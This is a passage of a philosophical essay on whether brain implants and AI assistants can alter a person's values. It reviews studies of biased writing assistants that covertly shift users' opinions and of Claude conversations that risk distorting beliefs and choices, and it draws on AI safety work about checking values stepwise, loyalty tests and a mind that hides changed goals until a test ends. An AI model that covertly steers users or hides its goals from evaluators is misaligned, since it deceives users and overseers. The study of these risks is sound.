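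In one of the stories, described by MIT News, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. Compared with pulses to another part of the brain, pulses to this region led people to rate such failed attempts at harm as more permissible. Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* describes the effect as temporary.

The experiment measured judgements about strangers in stories, so it doesn't show that the volunteers' values changed. The pulses may have made it harder for them to take bad intentions into account without making them care less about those intentions, just as Ana might punish the wrong pupil if she misheard who had started a fight. That would still matter for Ana. If an implant dulled her sense of other people's intentions, she would treat them differently while believing that her principles hadn't changed.

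Later experiments don't fully agree with this one. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016) found that passing a weak electric current through the same region affected judgements of accidents but not of failed attempts. In a group of 16, a low current meant to dampen activity made people blame accidental harm slightly more, though the result was only marginally significant. In a second experiment, a stronger current made people punish accidents less. That experiment also asked about punishment instead of blame, so it is hard to tell which change reversed the result. Scientists can evidently disturb moral judgements for a short time, but they can't yet reliably predict which judgements will change or in which direction.

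### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI system can influence a healthy brain without a physical connection to it. A flattering chatbot gave people false memories of a robbery through conversation, and writing assistants can similarly shift people's opinions.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about how social media affects society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that offered to continue their sentences in grey text. The researchers had set it to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion (Waldron, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*,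 2023).

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the writing task, people's stated attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

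People didn't notice that their opinions had shifted, and explaining the assistant's bias to them, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This suggests that telling Ana how her implant is biased may not protect her.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence works. The researchers analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and concluded that people stopped searching their memories for ideas and began evaluating and elaborating on the ones the assistant showed them. Ana's implant would have the same effect when it completes her sentences before she has found the words. Even if she rejected every bad suggestion, she might never think of the point she would have made without the implant.

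People may also let an assistant speak for them without changing their minds. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned their input into a paragraph. The researchers then asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23 percent of the time, and most of the changes were minor. The paragraphs may have been accurate, or people may not have bothered to fix ones that were close enough. The result concerns the opinions people presented as their own, which may differ from the ones they hold.

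None of these experiments measured values. Suppose a woman who cares both about victims of crime and about giving people a second chance writes about whether felons should vote, and the assistant keeps mentioning the victims. She may end up half a point less favourable because she was thinking about victims and not about second chances. Her opinion has changed, but she still holds both values. A survey at the end of a writing task also can't show whether she would give the same answer a month later.

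Ana would receive suggestions for years, so a small effect might build up. But multiplying half a point by the number of suggestions would not give a reliable total, because the effect might fade between sessions or shrink as she got used to the system. It might also grow if she came to rely on the system more and argued with it less.

### Handing over judgements and decisions

If Ana's system answers her letters and chooses her doctor, she no longer does either herself. Many people already hand similar tasks to chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often they might leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that went against their values. By values they meant deep principles that guide a person across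 many situations. Ana's concern for her pupils is a value in roughly this sense.

The paper's example is a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might persuade him that the forest is scrubland, which would distort his view of reality. It might pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, which would distort his value judgement. Or he might know the facts, care about the forest and ask the system to draft a public comment, which then misstates his position, so that only his action would be distorted.

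A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They counted potential for value judgement distortion when a user handed moral judgements to Claude. It was mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion and severe if they systematically left moral questions to it. They counted potential for action distortion when a user handed over decisions or actions that involve values. Asking whether to send a message now was mild, and leaving many decisions in different areas of life to Claude was severe.

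The table shows rates of severe potential from Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the four researchers. The last column shows the share of conversations with signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying they regretted a message.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
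| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

Signs of distorted action were slightly more common than severe potential for it, because the researchers also looked for these signs in moderate cases. Mild potential was far more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind of distortion. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

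Some users let Claude script their romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked it whether their partners were manipulating them and accepted its verdict. Some who had sent messages that Claude drafted came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could still recognise that the messages didn't fit their values, which suggests that those values had survived.

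The failure to find any distorted value judgements is much less reassuring, because the method relied largely on people expressing regret. Like the victim of Carlsmith's imagined brainwashing, someone who had adopted Claude's values would probably approve of the change and not complain. Sharma and colleagues similarly compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. Most users who had adopted false beliefs also kept believing them.

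Users' ratings are no better as a warning, because people tended to like handing over a decision until they saw the result. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. Approval fell well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a value judgement or action had actually gone wrong.

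The figures are rough. Claude models did the classifying, and although more than 95 percent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" counted as close enough when a person said "mild". The results may not apply to other assistants, whose users and behaviour differ. Most importantly, the researchers looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see whether a user came to rely on Claude more from month to month. Moderate and severe potential did become more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but different people may have been giving ratings by the end, so this doesn't show that any individual had changed.

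Handing over work isn't harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, but who live by their values as well as before. Ana could likewise stop doing her own tax return without losing anything she cares about. But if she stopped judging whether she had been unfair to a pupil, she would lose part of how she finds out what she values and notices when her values change.

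### Following values through an implant

Unlike Ana, the Parkinson's patients were being treated for a disease, and the people who wrote with AI could close the program. The experiments with memory implants came closer to enhancement, but they tested whether patients recognised pictures rather than their values. None of these studies followed a person's values from before an enhancing implant to years afterwards.

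To test whether an implant changes people's values, researchers would need to ask patients what they cared about before the operation and record which choices they made when their values conflicted. They would need a comparison group with the same illness and no implant, since illness and age change people too. They would also have to ask relatives, because a patient whose values had changed might not notice. Switching the device off for a while could show whether a change lasted only while it was running, though it wouldn't undo what the brain had learned from years of the device's suggestions. Once artificial parts had replaced tissue that a patient needed in order to think, nobody could switch them off to find out what the patient would have cared about without them.

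## Consenting to a change in one's own values

Before replacing a patient's hip, a surgeon obtains informed consent by explaining the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and letting the patient agree or refuse without pressure. This works well for a hip replacement because the patient has a fair idea of what walking without pain would be like, and because the operation won't change how much he wants to walk. An enhancement that alters values makes both conditions harder to meet. If Ana is offered a brain implant that would do this, she may be unable to imagine thinking with it, and once she has it, she may not judge it by the preferences that led her to consent.

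Morente Parra, in *BCI, Personal Identity and Autonomy. Ulysses on the Ship of Theseus*, thinks informed consent alone may not be enough for implants that write to the brain. An implant that only reads brain activity mainly threatens privacy, while one that writes to the brain can affect a person's decisions, including any later decision about the implant.

### What Ana can't imagine

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argued that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. Her argument can be adapted to Ana:

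1. Ana decides in the ordinary way, by asking what her life would be like with the implant and without it.
2. To decide rationally in this way, she needs at least a rough value for each of those lives.
3. She can't know what a radically new kind of experience is like until she has had it, so she can't give it even a rough value.
4. Living with the implant would be a radically new kind of experience.
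5. So she can't rationally choose the implant, or refuse it, on the basis of what it would be like.

Paul supports the third premise with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour but still learns something when she first sees red. Until then, she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help, because she would still have to put a value on each option's worst outcome.

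Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the implant does. An implant that only answers questions may be too much like a good memory to count as radically new, but one that let Ana follow forty conversations at once probably would count.

Paul distinguishes this kind of novelty from a change in core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite, an Australian spread, teaches people something they couldn't have imagined but rarely changes what they care about. If a technician made Ana indifferent to her pupils, her core preferences would change, but she could imagine the result because she is already indifferent to golf. A transformative choice has an outcome that the person can't imagine in advance and that changes the preferences she would judge it by. Ana can't assign a value to an option whose outcome she can't imagine. If that option would also change her preferences, she has two sets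 of values to judge it by and no obvious way to choose between them.

### Testimony, statistics and curiosity

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate how good an experience would be without fully knowing what it is like. In their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a positive experience, though nobody can describe it. Someone who hears this has a good reason to look.

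Paul accepts that statistics could make a choice rational, but only if the person ignores her own feelings. Her example is Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless because of evidence that she would be better off without one. Paul finds this bizarre, and it is an odd way to decide whether to have children, but patients do something similar whenever they rely on a surgeon's success rates. Statistics could therefore supply much of what informed consent needs, as long as there are earlier patients who resemble Ana.

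The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that the second condition can easily fail. Even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, the figure might be only a tenth among those who decline an epidural, so a woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't rely on the average. Likewise, healthy students' experiences with an implant might be a poor guide for a teacher with a brain disease. The first people to undergo deep augmentation would have no figures to rely on.

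Ana may not need figures if her alternative is bad enough. The encyclopedia reports McKinnon's argument that a trans person with severe depression can rationally choose to transition without knowing what it will be like, because the alternative is so terrible. Ana's disease gives her a similar reason to accept a repair, but not an upgrade that does more than repair.

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul herself proposes that people can choose for the sake of discovery. Ana would then ask whether she wants to find out what augmented life is like and who she would become. She could answer without predicting whether she would enjoy that life. But Ana could be just as curious about life in a cult, so she would need some reason besides curiosity to prefer the implant.

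### Weighing present and future selves

Even with perfect information, Ana would have to decide which preferences should count, her current ones or those she would have after the change. Bykvist raises this question about a career-driven person who is deciding whether to become a parent and expects that parenthood would make her family-oriented.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a person's present and later values should both count. He compares a person to a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self's beliefs set the probability of each outcome used in the decision, and the value of an outcome is a weighted average of the values her different selves place on it. If the present self has weight w and a single later self has weight 1 − w, an option worth a to the present self and b to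 the later one scores wa + (1 − w)b.

Suppose staying unaugmented would be worth 10 to Ana now and 8 to her later, unaugmented self, while augmenting would be worth 4 to her now and 12 to her later, augmented self.

| Option | Value to Ana now | Value to the later self who results | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 |
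| Augment | 4 | 12 | 8 | 9.6 |

Staying scores higher when the present and the future have equal weight, but augmenting scores higher when the present has a weight of 0.3 and the future 0.7. If w is the weight on the present, staying scores 8 + 2w and augmenting scores 12 − 8w, so the two are equal when w is 0.4.

Pettigrew's method can also handle uncertainty about how Ana will change. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her augmented self will value the new life at 12 and a 40 percent chance that she will value it at 2, the expected value is 8. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, augmenting then scores 6.8, which is lower than the score for staying as she is.

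### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew bases the weights largely on how closely the selves are connected, an idea he takes from Parfit. Two selves may share memories, beliefs, ways of thinking or values, and one may have made sacrifices that benefit the other.

The weights can therefore differ between options. Suppose Ana gives her later self a weight of 0.7 if she stays but only 0.4 if she augments, because augmentation would make her less like she is now. Staying then scores 8.6 and augmenting 7.2. Basing weights on connection makes drastic change harder to justify, since the more an operation would transform Ana, the less her later enthusiasm counts in its favour.

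People may also owe something to their past selves. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who spent years practising music and studying so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier sacrifices helped her win a university place, and Pettigrew argues that she can reasonably give some weight to the values behind them. He thinks she may sometimes even be obliged to do so. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he compares the duty people have to their other selves with a moral duty.

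This could change Ana's decision. Suppose her younger self, who trained for years to teach without a machine's help, would have given staying a value of 10 and augmenting a value of 2. If that self gets a weight of 0.2, and present and future Ana split the rest 3 to 7, staying scores 8.88 and augmenting 8.08. Connection gives Ana a principled reason to raise or lower a weight, but she can't use it to determine whether the right figure is 0.2 or 0.1.

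### Whether two selves can share a scale

The calculation also assumes that Ana's 4 and her augmented self's 12 are on the same scale. To measure one self's values, Pettigrew uses a method developed by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Ana gives her worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 100. She then compares the outcome she wants to measure with a gamble between those two, and finds the chance of getting the best one at which the gamble is exactly as good as that outcome. If that chance is 40 percent, the outcome is worth 40.

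Her augmented self could do the same, but her 100 might represent a stronger or weaker desire than Ana's. Averaging the two sets of scores could be like averaging temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If each of the augmented self's units were worth half of one of Ana's, her 12 would become 6 on Ana's scale. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, augmenting would then score 5.4 instead of 9.6.

Treating everyone's best and worst outcomes as equally good and bad doesn't solve this, because someone could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse form of torture. Pettigrew prefers to compare differences in value. For example, a woman who has joined the police might judge that the increase in how much she values her new life equals the strength of her old preference for a life with chocolate ice cream over one with vanilla. Two suitable comparisons of this kind are enough to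 put the values of her past and present selves on one scale.

This seems workable for a career change. But Ana has to decide before her augmented self exists to make the comparison. That self would also have to remember how strongly she used to want things, so an implant that edits her memories could distort the comparison.

A further difficulty, which Pettigrew acknowledges, is that his method can rank the same options differently depending on how finely they are described. In his example, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. But when he distinguishes between Sophie being an introvert and being an extrovert, and assumes that his feelings about each will shift as he gets to know her, the score for adopting falls to 0. He proposes describing the options in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. Ana can't do that if her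 augmented self will care about things she can't yet conceive of, so Paul's problem returns.

According to the encyclopedia, Paul has also objected that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people. Ana usually thinks of tomorrow's headache as her own, not another person's. The objection is weaker when the change is drastic, because Ana might then regard her later self as something like a stranger.

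### When the procedure makes people glad of it

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to fit their circumstances. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An implant could produce such preferences directly.

Pettigrew's averaging doesn't prevent this by itself. Suppose a manufacturer designed the implant so that Ana's augmented self would value her new life at 70. Even if that self had only a tenth of the weight, augmenting would score 10.6 and staying 9.8. Pettigrew could give that self even less weight because a device had produced its enthusiasm. But then the decision would depend mainly on a judgement about how Ana's values changed, and the averaging would add little.

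People's later approval is an unreliable test of a change in their values. It is also an unreliable test of nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem with nudges, and a later paper by Pettigrew looks for a better test.

A user's statement that they are satisfied with an implant is evidence that it helped them only if people it helped are more likely to say this than people it harmed. If 95 percent of both groups would say it, the statement is not evidence either way. If only half of the people it harmed would say it, the statement nearly doubles the odds that the implant helped, since 0.95 divided by 0.5 is 1.9.

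Being glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor guide to whether it was right, even when nobody has tampered with the person's brain. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child and not another. She should still wait. When she is glad later, she is comparing the child she loves with one she never met. It would be fairer to compare how good each life would seem to her while she was living it. The two may seem equally good, but she now strongly prefers to have a healthy child, and that is a reason to wait.

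Later satisfaction can still be informative. People who become disabled often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, and they may know something outsiders don't. It matters whether they have found things worth valuing or something has merely raised their ratings. Ana could learn more by asking implant users what they now do and care about than by asking whether they are glad.

### Aspiring to values one doesn't yet have

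So far, Ana has been deciding whether to let something change her. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes people who instead work to acquire new values. Callard calls this aspiration and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. Giving up vegetarianism was self-cultivation for Callard, because she already valued being a good guest and refusing her Hungarian relatives' food conflicted with that.

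Her decision to study Classics was different. When she began her doctorate, she could have said only that she hoped for "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She gradually came to see what was valuable in the subject.

*Proleptic Reasons* gives Callard's account of why this can be rational. Someone trying to appreciate classical music knows that she doesn't yet fully grasp its value and wants to do better. Callard thinks this gives her a special kind of reason, which doesn't depend on satisfying values she already has. A sceptic could say that curiosity and trust in a good teacher explain the same behaviour. But even if the sceptic is right about the reasons, Callard has described a real alternative to deciding all at once. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* explains that she rejects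 the assumption that deliberation must end in a single decision to be changed, and that the change then happens by itself.

An operation that made Ana love opera overnight wouldn't be aspiration, because her new love wouldn't be a response to anything she had heard in the music. An implant that helped her remember themes across a four-hour performance could assist aspiration, since she would still have to listen and might still be bored. An aspirant can discover that a value isn't for her (Callard calls her own career as a classicist "brief and doomed"), but that is much harder if a device supplies the enthusiasm.

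Spreading a change over time can also hide it. In a 2006 essay, Edna Ullmann-Margalit described "big decisions" as ones that alter the core of a person and can't be undone. She doubted that people can make them rationally, because the person who would judge the result isn't the person who chose. She also noticed that people sometimes drift into such changes through small steps, without facing the larger decision. Ana might approve one update that corrects her spelling, another that arranges her diary and a third that suggests what to do with her weekends. Even if every consent form were accurate, she might never be asked whether she wants to become the person that twenty updates would produce.

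### Binding a later self

Ana could try to protect her present values by leaving instructions. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In a psychiatric Ulysses contract, a patient, often with bipolar disorder, authorises treatment in advance because she expects to refuse it during her next episode. Advance directives more often cover times when the patient can't decide at all.

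Ulysses is an easy case because he returns to his old priorities when the song ends, whereas Augmented Ana may never return to hers. In this respect she is more like Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Ronald Dworkin discussed in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia.

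Dworkin thought doctors should follow Margo's directive. He argued that people have an interest in pleasant experiences, but also "critical interests" in whether their life as a whole goes well by their own standards. Margo could still enjoy herself but could no longer judge her life as a whole, so he thought her earlier judgement still had authority. Rebecca Dresser disagreed in a 1995 reply. She argued that people who sign directives may know little about what life with dementia would be like, and that many care less about their lives as a whole than Dworkin supposed. She thought doctors should protect the patient in front of them, who may still have a life worth living.

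Dworkin's argument would help Ana bind her later self only if the implant damaged her judgement. He gave the earlier Margo authority because the later Margo had lost the ability to judge her life as a whole, whereas the implant might make Ana better at this. Dresser's point about ignorance also counts against Ana, who may be unable to imagine the life she wants to restrict. But neither argument rules out that the implant could make Ana stop caring about some things while leaving her articulate and clever, a change that simple tests of competence wouldn't detect.

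A limited contract is easier to defend than a permanent one. Ana could require a month's delay before her later self cancels a safeguard, and name her sister as someone the doctors must consult during that time. The delay would give both selves a say, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to remove a working implant against her later self's wishes.

### When colleagues have already agreed

Ana might also consent because refusing would put her at a disadvantage at work. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told an audience at TED 2026 that they would eventually put a chip in their brains. Someone at work would get one first, he said, and others would hold out for a while and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". The article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted expresses doubt that people will soon merge with AI, but even a modest advantage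 at work would be enough to create the pressure Phoenix describes.

With equal weights, staying scored 9 for Ana and augmenting scored 8. Suppose other teachers get implants, parents begin to ask for augmented teachers, and the value of staying falls by 3 for both her present and her later self. Staying now scores 6, so Ana prefers augmenting, although she values it no more than before. If the other teachers had the same values and got implants for the same reason, each would end up with 8, when all of them could have had 9 by staying.

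Consent can be valid even when the alternative is bad. A patient with appendicitis has little choice about surgery, and surgeons rightly accept her consent. But nobody can make untreated appendicitis safe, whereas a school can let a teacher keep her job without an implant. If the school requires the implant, Ana's signature shows that she prefers it to losing her job, but not that she wants the values it may give her. A longer consent form wouldn't change that, but protecting teachers who refuse would make her agreement much better evidence of what she wants.

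## Checking each step of enhancement against earlier values

Stepwise approval is one proposed way to avoid drifting into a large change through small updates. Engineers enhance Ana in small steps and make each step permanent only if Ana, as she was just before it, would accept the result. If each version of Ana keeps the previous version's values, the last version will have the same values as the first, even if she can do much more.

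### Making a good person smarter

The idea comes from work on AI safety. Bostrom wanted to know how people could give acceptable goals to a system far more intelligent than they are. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's guide to part of his book, lists several methods. Programmers could try to work out what people value and write it into the system, but both steps seem hard. In the method Bostrom calls augmentation, they would instead start with a creature whose motives are already good and make it smarter. The creature might be an emulation, which is software that mimics a particular person's brain. It would probably begin with that person's desires.

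Bostrom saw that human motives are messy and poorly understood, and that enhancement might corrupt them. One member of the reading group feared that new abilities could upset the processes that keep a mind under control, citing the effects of brain injuries on character. The same reader preferred to start from an engineered AI that had been tested for years, because its builders could trace where its values came from.

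As a safeguard, Bostrom proposed that engineers enhance a few copies of an emulation while unenhanced copies studied the results. The others would get the enhancement only if these reviewers were satisfied. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggested that engineers could get a clear picture of a saved emulation's loyalties by putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations and by inspecting the software directly. Since experience might later change a copy's values, they could replace each one after a short time with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Shulman (2012) added in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable and humane.

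Nobody can save the state of Ana's brain and restore it later, so her doctors would have no unenhanced Ana to consult. They could still test her before and after each update and ask her sister.

### A hundred steps

Suppose each of 100 steps has a 0.99 chance of preserving Ana's values, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance that all 100 preserve them is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37, so she will probably lose some of them even though every step looked safe. If the chance at each step is 0.999, the chance that all 100 preserve them is about 0.90.

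Testing could make that difference. If one step in a hundred damages her values, and her doctors detect and fully reverse nine in ten of those steps, only about one step in a thousand does lasting damage.

These figures assume the steps are independent. If the only danger were one hidden fault that spoiled either every update or none, the chance of getting through all 100 would be 0.99. But an early step might damage Ana's judgement and make later damage harder to catch, and then her chances would be worse than calculated.

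Values can also drift gradually, in steps too small to detect. Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is Ana's present concern for her pupils and 100 is complete indifference, the best test detects only changes of more than 1 point. If each of 100 steps moves her 0.9 points towards indifference, she passes the test at every step and ends up at 90. If the steps move her in random directions, most of the changes cancel out. Her typical distance from where she started then grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps it is about 0.9 × 10, or 9 points.

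Small manufacturing errors would probably cause random drift. A company that earns more when Ana relies on its system could cause directed drift, because it would have the same reason to push her in the same direction at every update.

### Choosing the baseline

Directed drift goes unnoticed because each test compares Ana only with her previous version. If her doctors compare her with the original Ana instead, they catch it at the second step, when the total drift reaches 1.8 points. They could also compare her with the version from ten steps earlier, using the original until there have been ten steps.

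| Ana is compared with | Drift of 0.9 points a step is noticed | Most that could pass unnoticed in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version | never | 100 points |
| The version ten steps earlier | at the second step | 10 points |
| The original | at the second step | 1 point |

The fixed baseline also stops a lot of harmless random change. If each step moves Ana 0.9 points up or down at random, she has an even chance of being 1.8 points from where she started after two steps. If her doctors raised the limit to 20 points, random change would set off the alarm in only about 4 percent of cases over the 100 steps, but they wouldn't catch the directed drift until step 23, when Ana would already have lost a fifth of her concern.

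More seriously, distance from a baseline doesn't distinguish corruption from growth. If the young man whose parents taught him to despise his neighbours' religion had lost 0.9 points of contempt a year, a fixed baseline with a limit of 1 point would have stopped him in the second year, although he later endorsed the change. Comparing him with himself ten years earlier would have let him change by only a point a decade. Shulman similarly argues that officials restored regularly from the same saved state could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism, depending on which values were saved.

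It therefore seems better to use the baseline to prompt a review than to block changes automatically. When Ana passes the limit, her doctors would find out how she changed before deciding what to do. They would need records of what each update did and what the system had been showing her. Her own explanation wouldn't be enough, since the system might have supplied it.

The baseline could include a preserved mind as well as old test results. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility of preserving whole human minds as emulations and asking them what they think about later choices. An emulation of the early Ana could answer questions that no questionnaire had anticipated. But somebody would have to explain the thirty years since then to her, and a long explanation might change her values too. Restarting her from the saved state before each consultation would keep such changes from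 lasting, but somebody would have to convince her each time that the world had changed.

### Judging someone more capable

Even with a perfect record of her old values, Ana's earlier self might not understand the enhanced person she was judging. Bostrom pointed out that testers can validate a test only on minds within the existing range of ability, but would have to use it on minds outside that range. An enhanced mind whose goals had changed might also recognise the test and hide its new goals until the test was over.

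Enhancing Ana in small steps makes each change easier to judge, because Ana at step 40 should understand Ana at step 41 fairly well. This helps only if the judge is a recent version of her. However, the previous version misses slow drift, while the original Ana can detect the drift but understands the new Ana least. Using both as judges is better than using either alone, but it doesn't settle what to do when they disagree.

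Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asks in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether people and machines that start with somewhat distorted values would tend to correct them. In a comment, one reader describes two futures that people today might reject. In the first, people have become far more intelligent and make choices that nobody today could understand. In the second, they have electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and want nothing else. The reader thinks people today might be wrong to reject the first future but would be right to reject the second.

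To tell such cases apart, the reader suggests giving the facts known to both sides to a judge slightly more intelligent than either. But that judge would be the product of another enhancement and would need checking too. The reader also suggests distrusting any change that leaves people much less able to survive as hunter-gatherers. That test would rule out the electrodes, since their users would sit contentedly until they died of thirst. It wouldn't rule out making Ana indifferent to her pupils, and it might count against the implant that repairs her brain if she needed a power supply to keep thinking.

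### When the judge has already changed

Another weakness of stepwise approval is that after the first step, the Ana who approves each change has already been altered. Suppose step 12 leaves her concern for her pupils intact but makes her a little bored by questions about whether she is changing. She will examine step 13 less carefully, and by step 50 she may be signing the forms without reading them.

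Whether such errors grow or shrink depends on what Ana still wants. Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that an AI with a distorted version of someone's preferences would tend to pass on the distortion or make it worse. If the AI instead aimed to satisfy the person's actual preferences, it would try to understand them better, so it could correct its early mistakes. Likewise, a step that weakened Ana's patience would leave her with a reason to ask for repairs, unless it also weakened her wish to stay true to her earlier values.

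*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* compares this kind of self-correction to a ball in a bowl. The post describes simulated copies of a researcher who take on longer and longer tasks. It argues that small errors might compound from one stage to the next if nobody were watching for them, but that faithful copies would be watching. The copies could also be made diverse so that they were likely to make different mistakes. Diversity would help a group, but it isn't available to a single patient, and relying on faithful copies assumes that the early stages went well.

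*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes the comparison with a bowl. It describes the hope placed in corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as a small extension of normal engineering, which means building bad versions, watching them break and trying again. If Ana were enhanced this way, the version that breaks would be a person.

Dai questions whether people start inside the bowl at all. Many already give too much weight to the ideology of their time, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. If Ana starts this way, careful checking could preserve the habits that stop her from noticing her mistakes.

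### Going back

Stepwise approval also requires a way to undo a bad step. This is technically simple with an emulation, because engineers can delete the current version and restart the saved one. Shulman notes that on views of survival like Parfit's, which emphasise psychological links, being deleted and restored might be no worse for the emulation than waking up with no memory of a night of heavy drinking.

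That comparison is reasonable for a single night. But if Ana's doctors discover at step 60 that something went wrong at step 12, restoring the version from step 11 would erase years of friendships, lessons and thoughts, many of them unrelated to the fault. On Parfit's view, the loss grows with the number of psychological links that the restored woman lacks. Someone who thinks each running emulation is a separate subject will say that replacing Ana with the earlier version kills one woman and starts another. Bostrom suggested storing stopped emulations and restarting them later in better conditions, which would at least keep the loss from being permanent.

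A complete reversal may be impossible in a living brain, since the brain keeps what it learned while an implant was on. The later Ana may also refuse it, even if her earlier self signed something like a Ulysses contract.

In Shulman's most stable arrangement, emulations avoid the conflict by agreeing in advance to be deleted before their values can diverge. They belong to what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The arrangement might preserve a set of values almost indefinitely, but only because each member is deleted before it can reconsider them.

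### Outside the conditions that formed them

All these checks look for changes in Ana's values. Dai worries that human values could fail without changing. A program trained on a narrow range of examples can give senseless answers outside that range, and he suspects that human values are similar. People acquired their values under particular conditions, and under very different conditions those values might lead to nearly random answers.

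In one of his examples, a computer game accidentally produces creatures that seem conscious. He asks whether the player may switch the game off, and whether it matters if she saves it first or if identical creatures are living in other copies. Most people have no settled answer, and refusing ever to switch anything off could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere.

Enhancement could put Ana in this position in her own life. She has always believed in giving a struggling pupil her full attention. If an implant lets her hold forty conversations at once, it isn't clear what full attention requires, or whether the pupil is still getting it. She could score the same as before on every test of concern for her pupils and still have no reliable way to tell how she should now act on that concern.

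People have some protection, since gut feelings and deliberate reasoning can check each other. Horror at the idea of a massacre can stop someone whose theory supports one. Dai agrees that this helps, but notes that both can be wrong in the same direction, and doubts that they would protect people from an AI system very good at finding persuasive arguments. His worry is a conjecture, and people have applied old values to new circumstances before, often after long argument. Still, the worry gives Ana a reason to test how each new ability affects her decisions in unfamiliar situations, as well as whether her answers to familiar questions have changed.

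### Education as a precedent

The best argument for stepwise approval is that people already grow up much like this. A six-year-old can't judge the values she will have at thirty, and nobody thinks she should be able to veto them. She learns to read, then to argue, then to criticise what her teachers told her, and at most stages she can understand roughly what comes next. Many adults endorse the result even though it would have baffled them as children.

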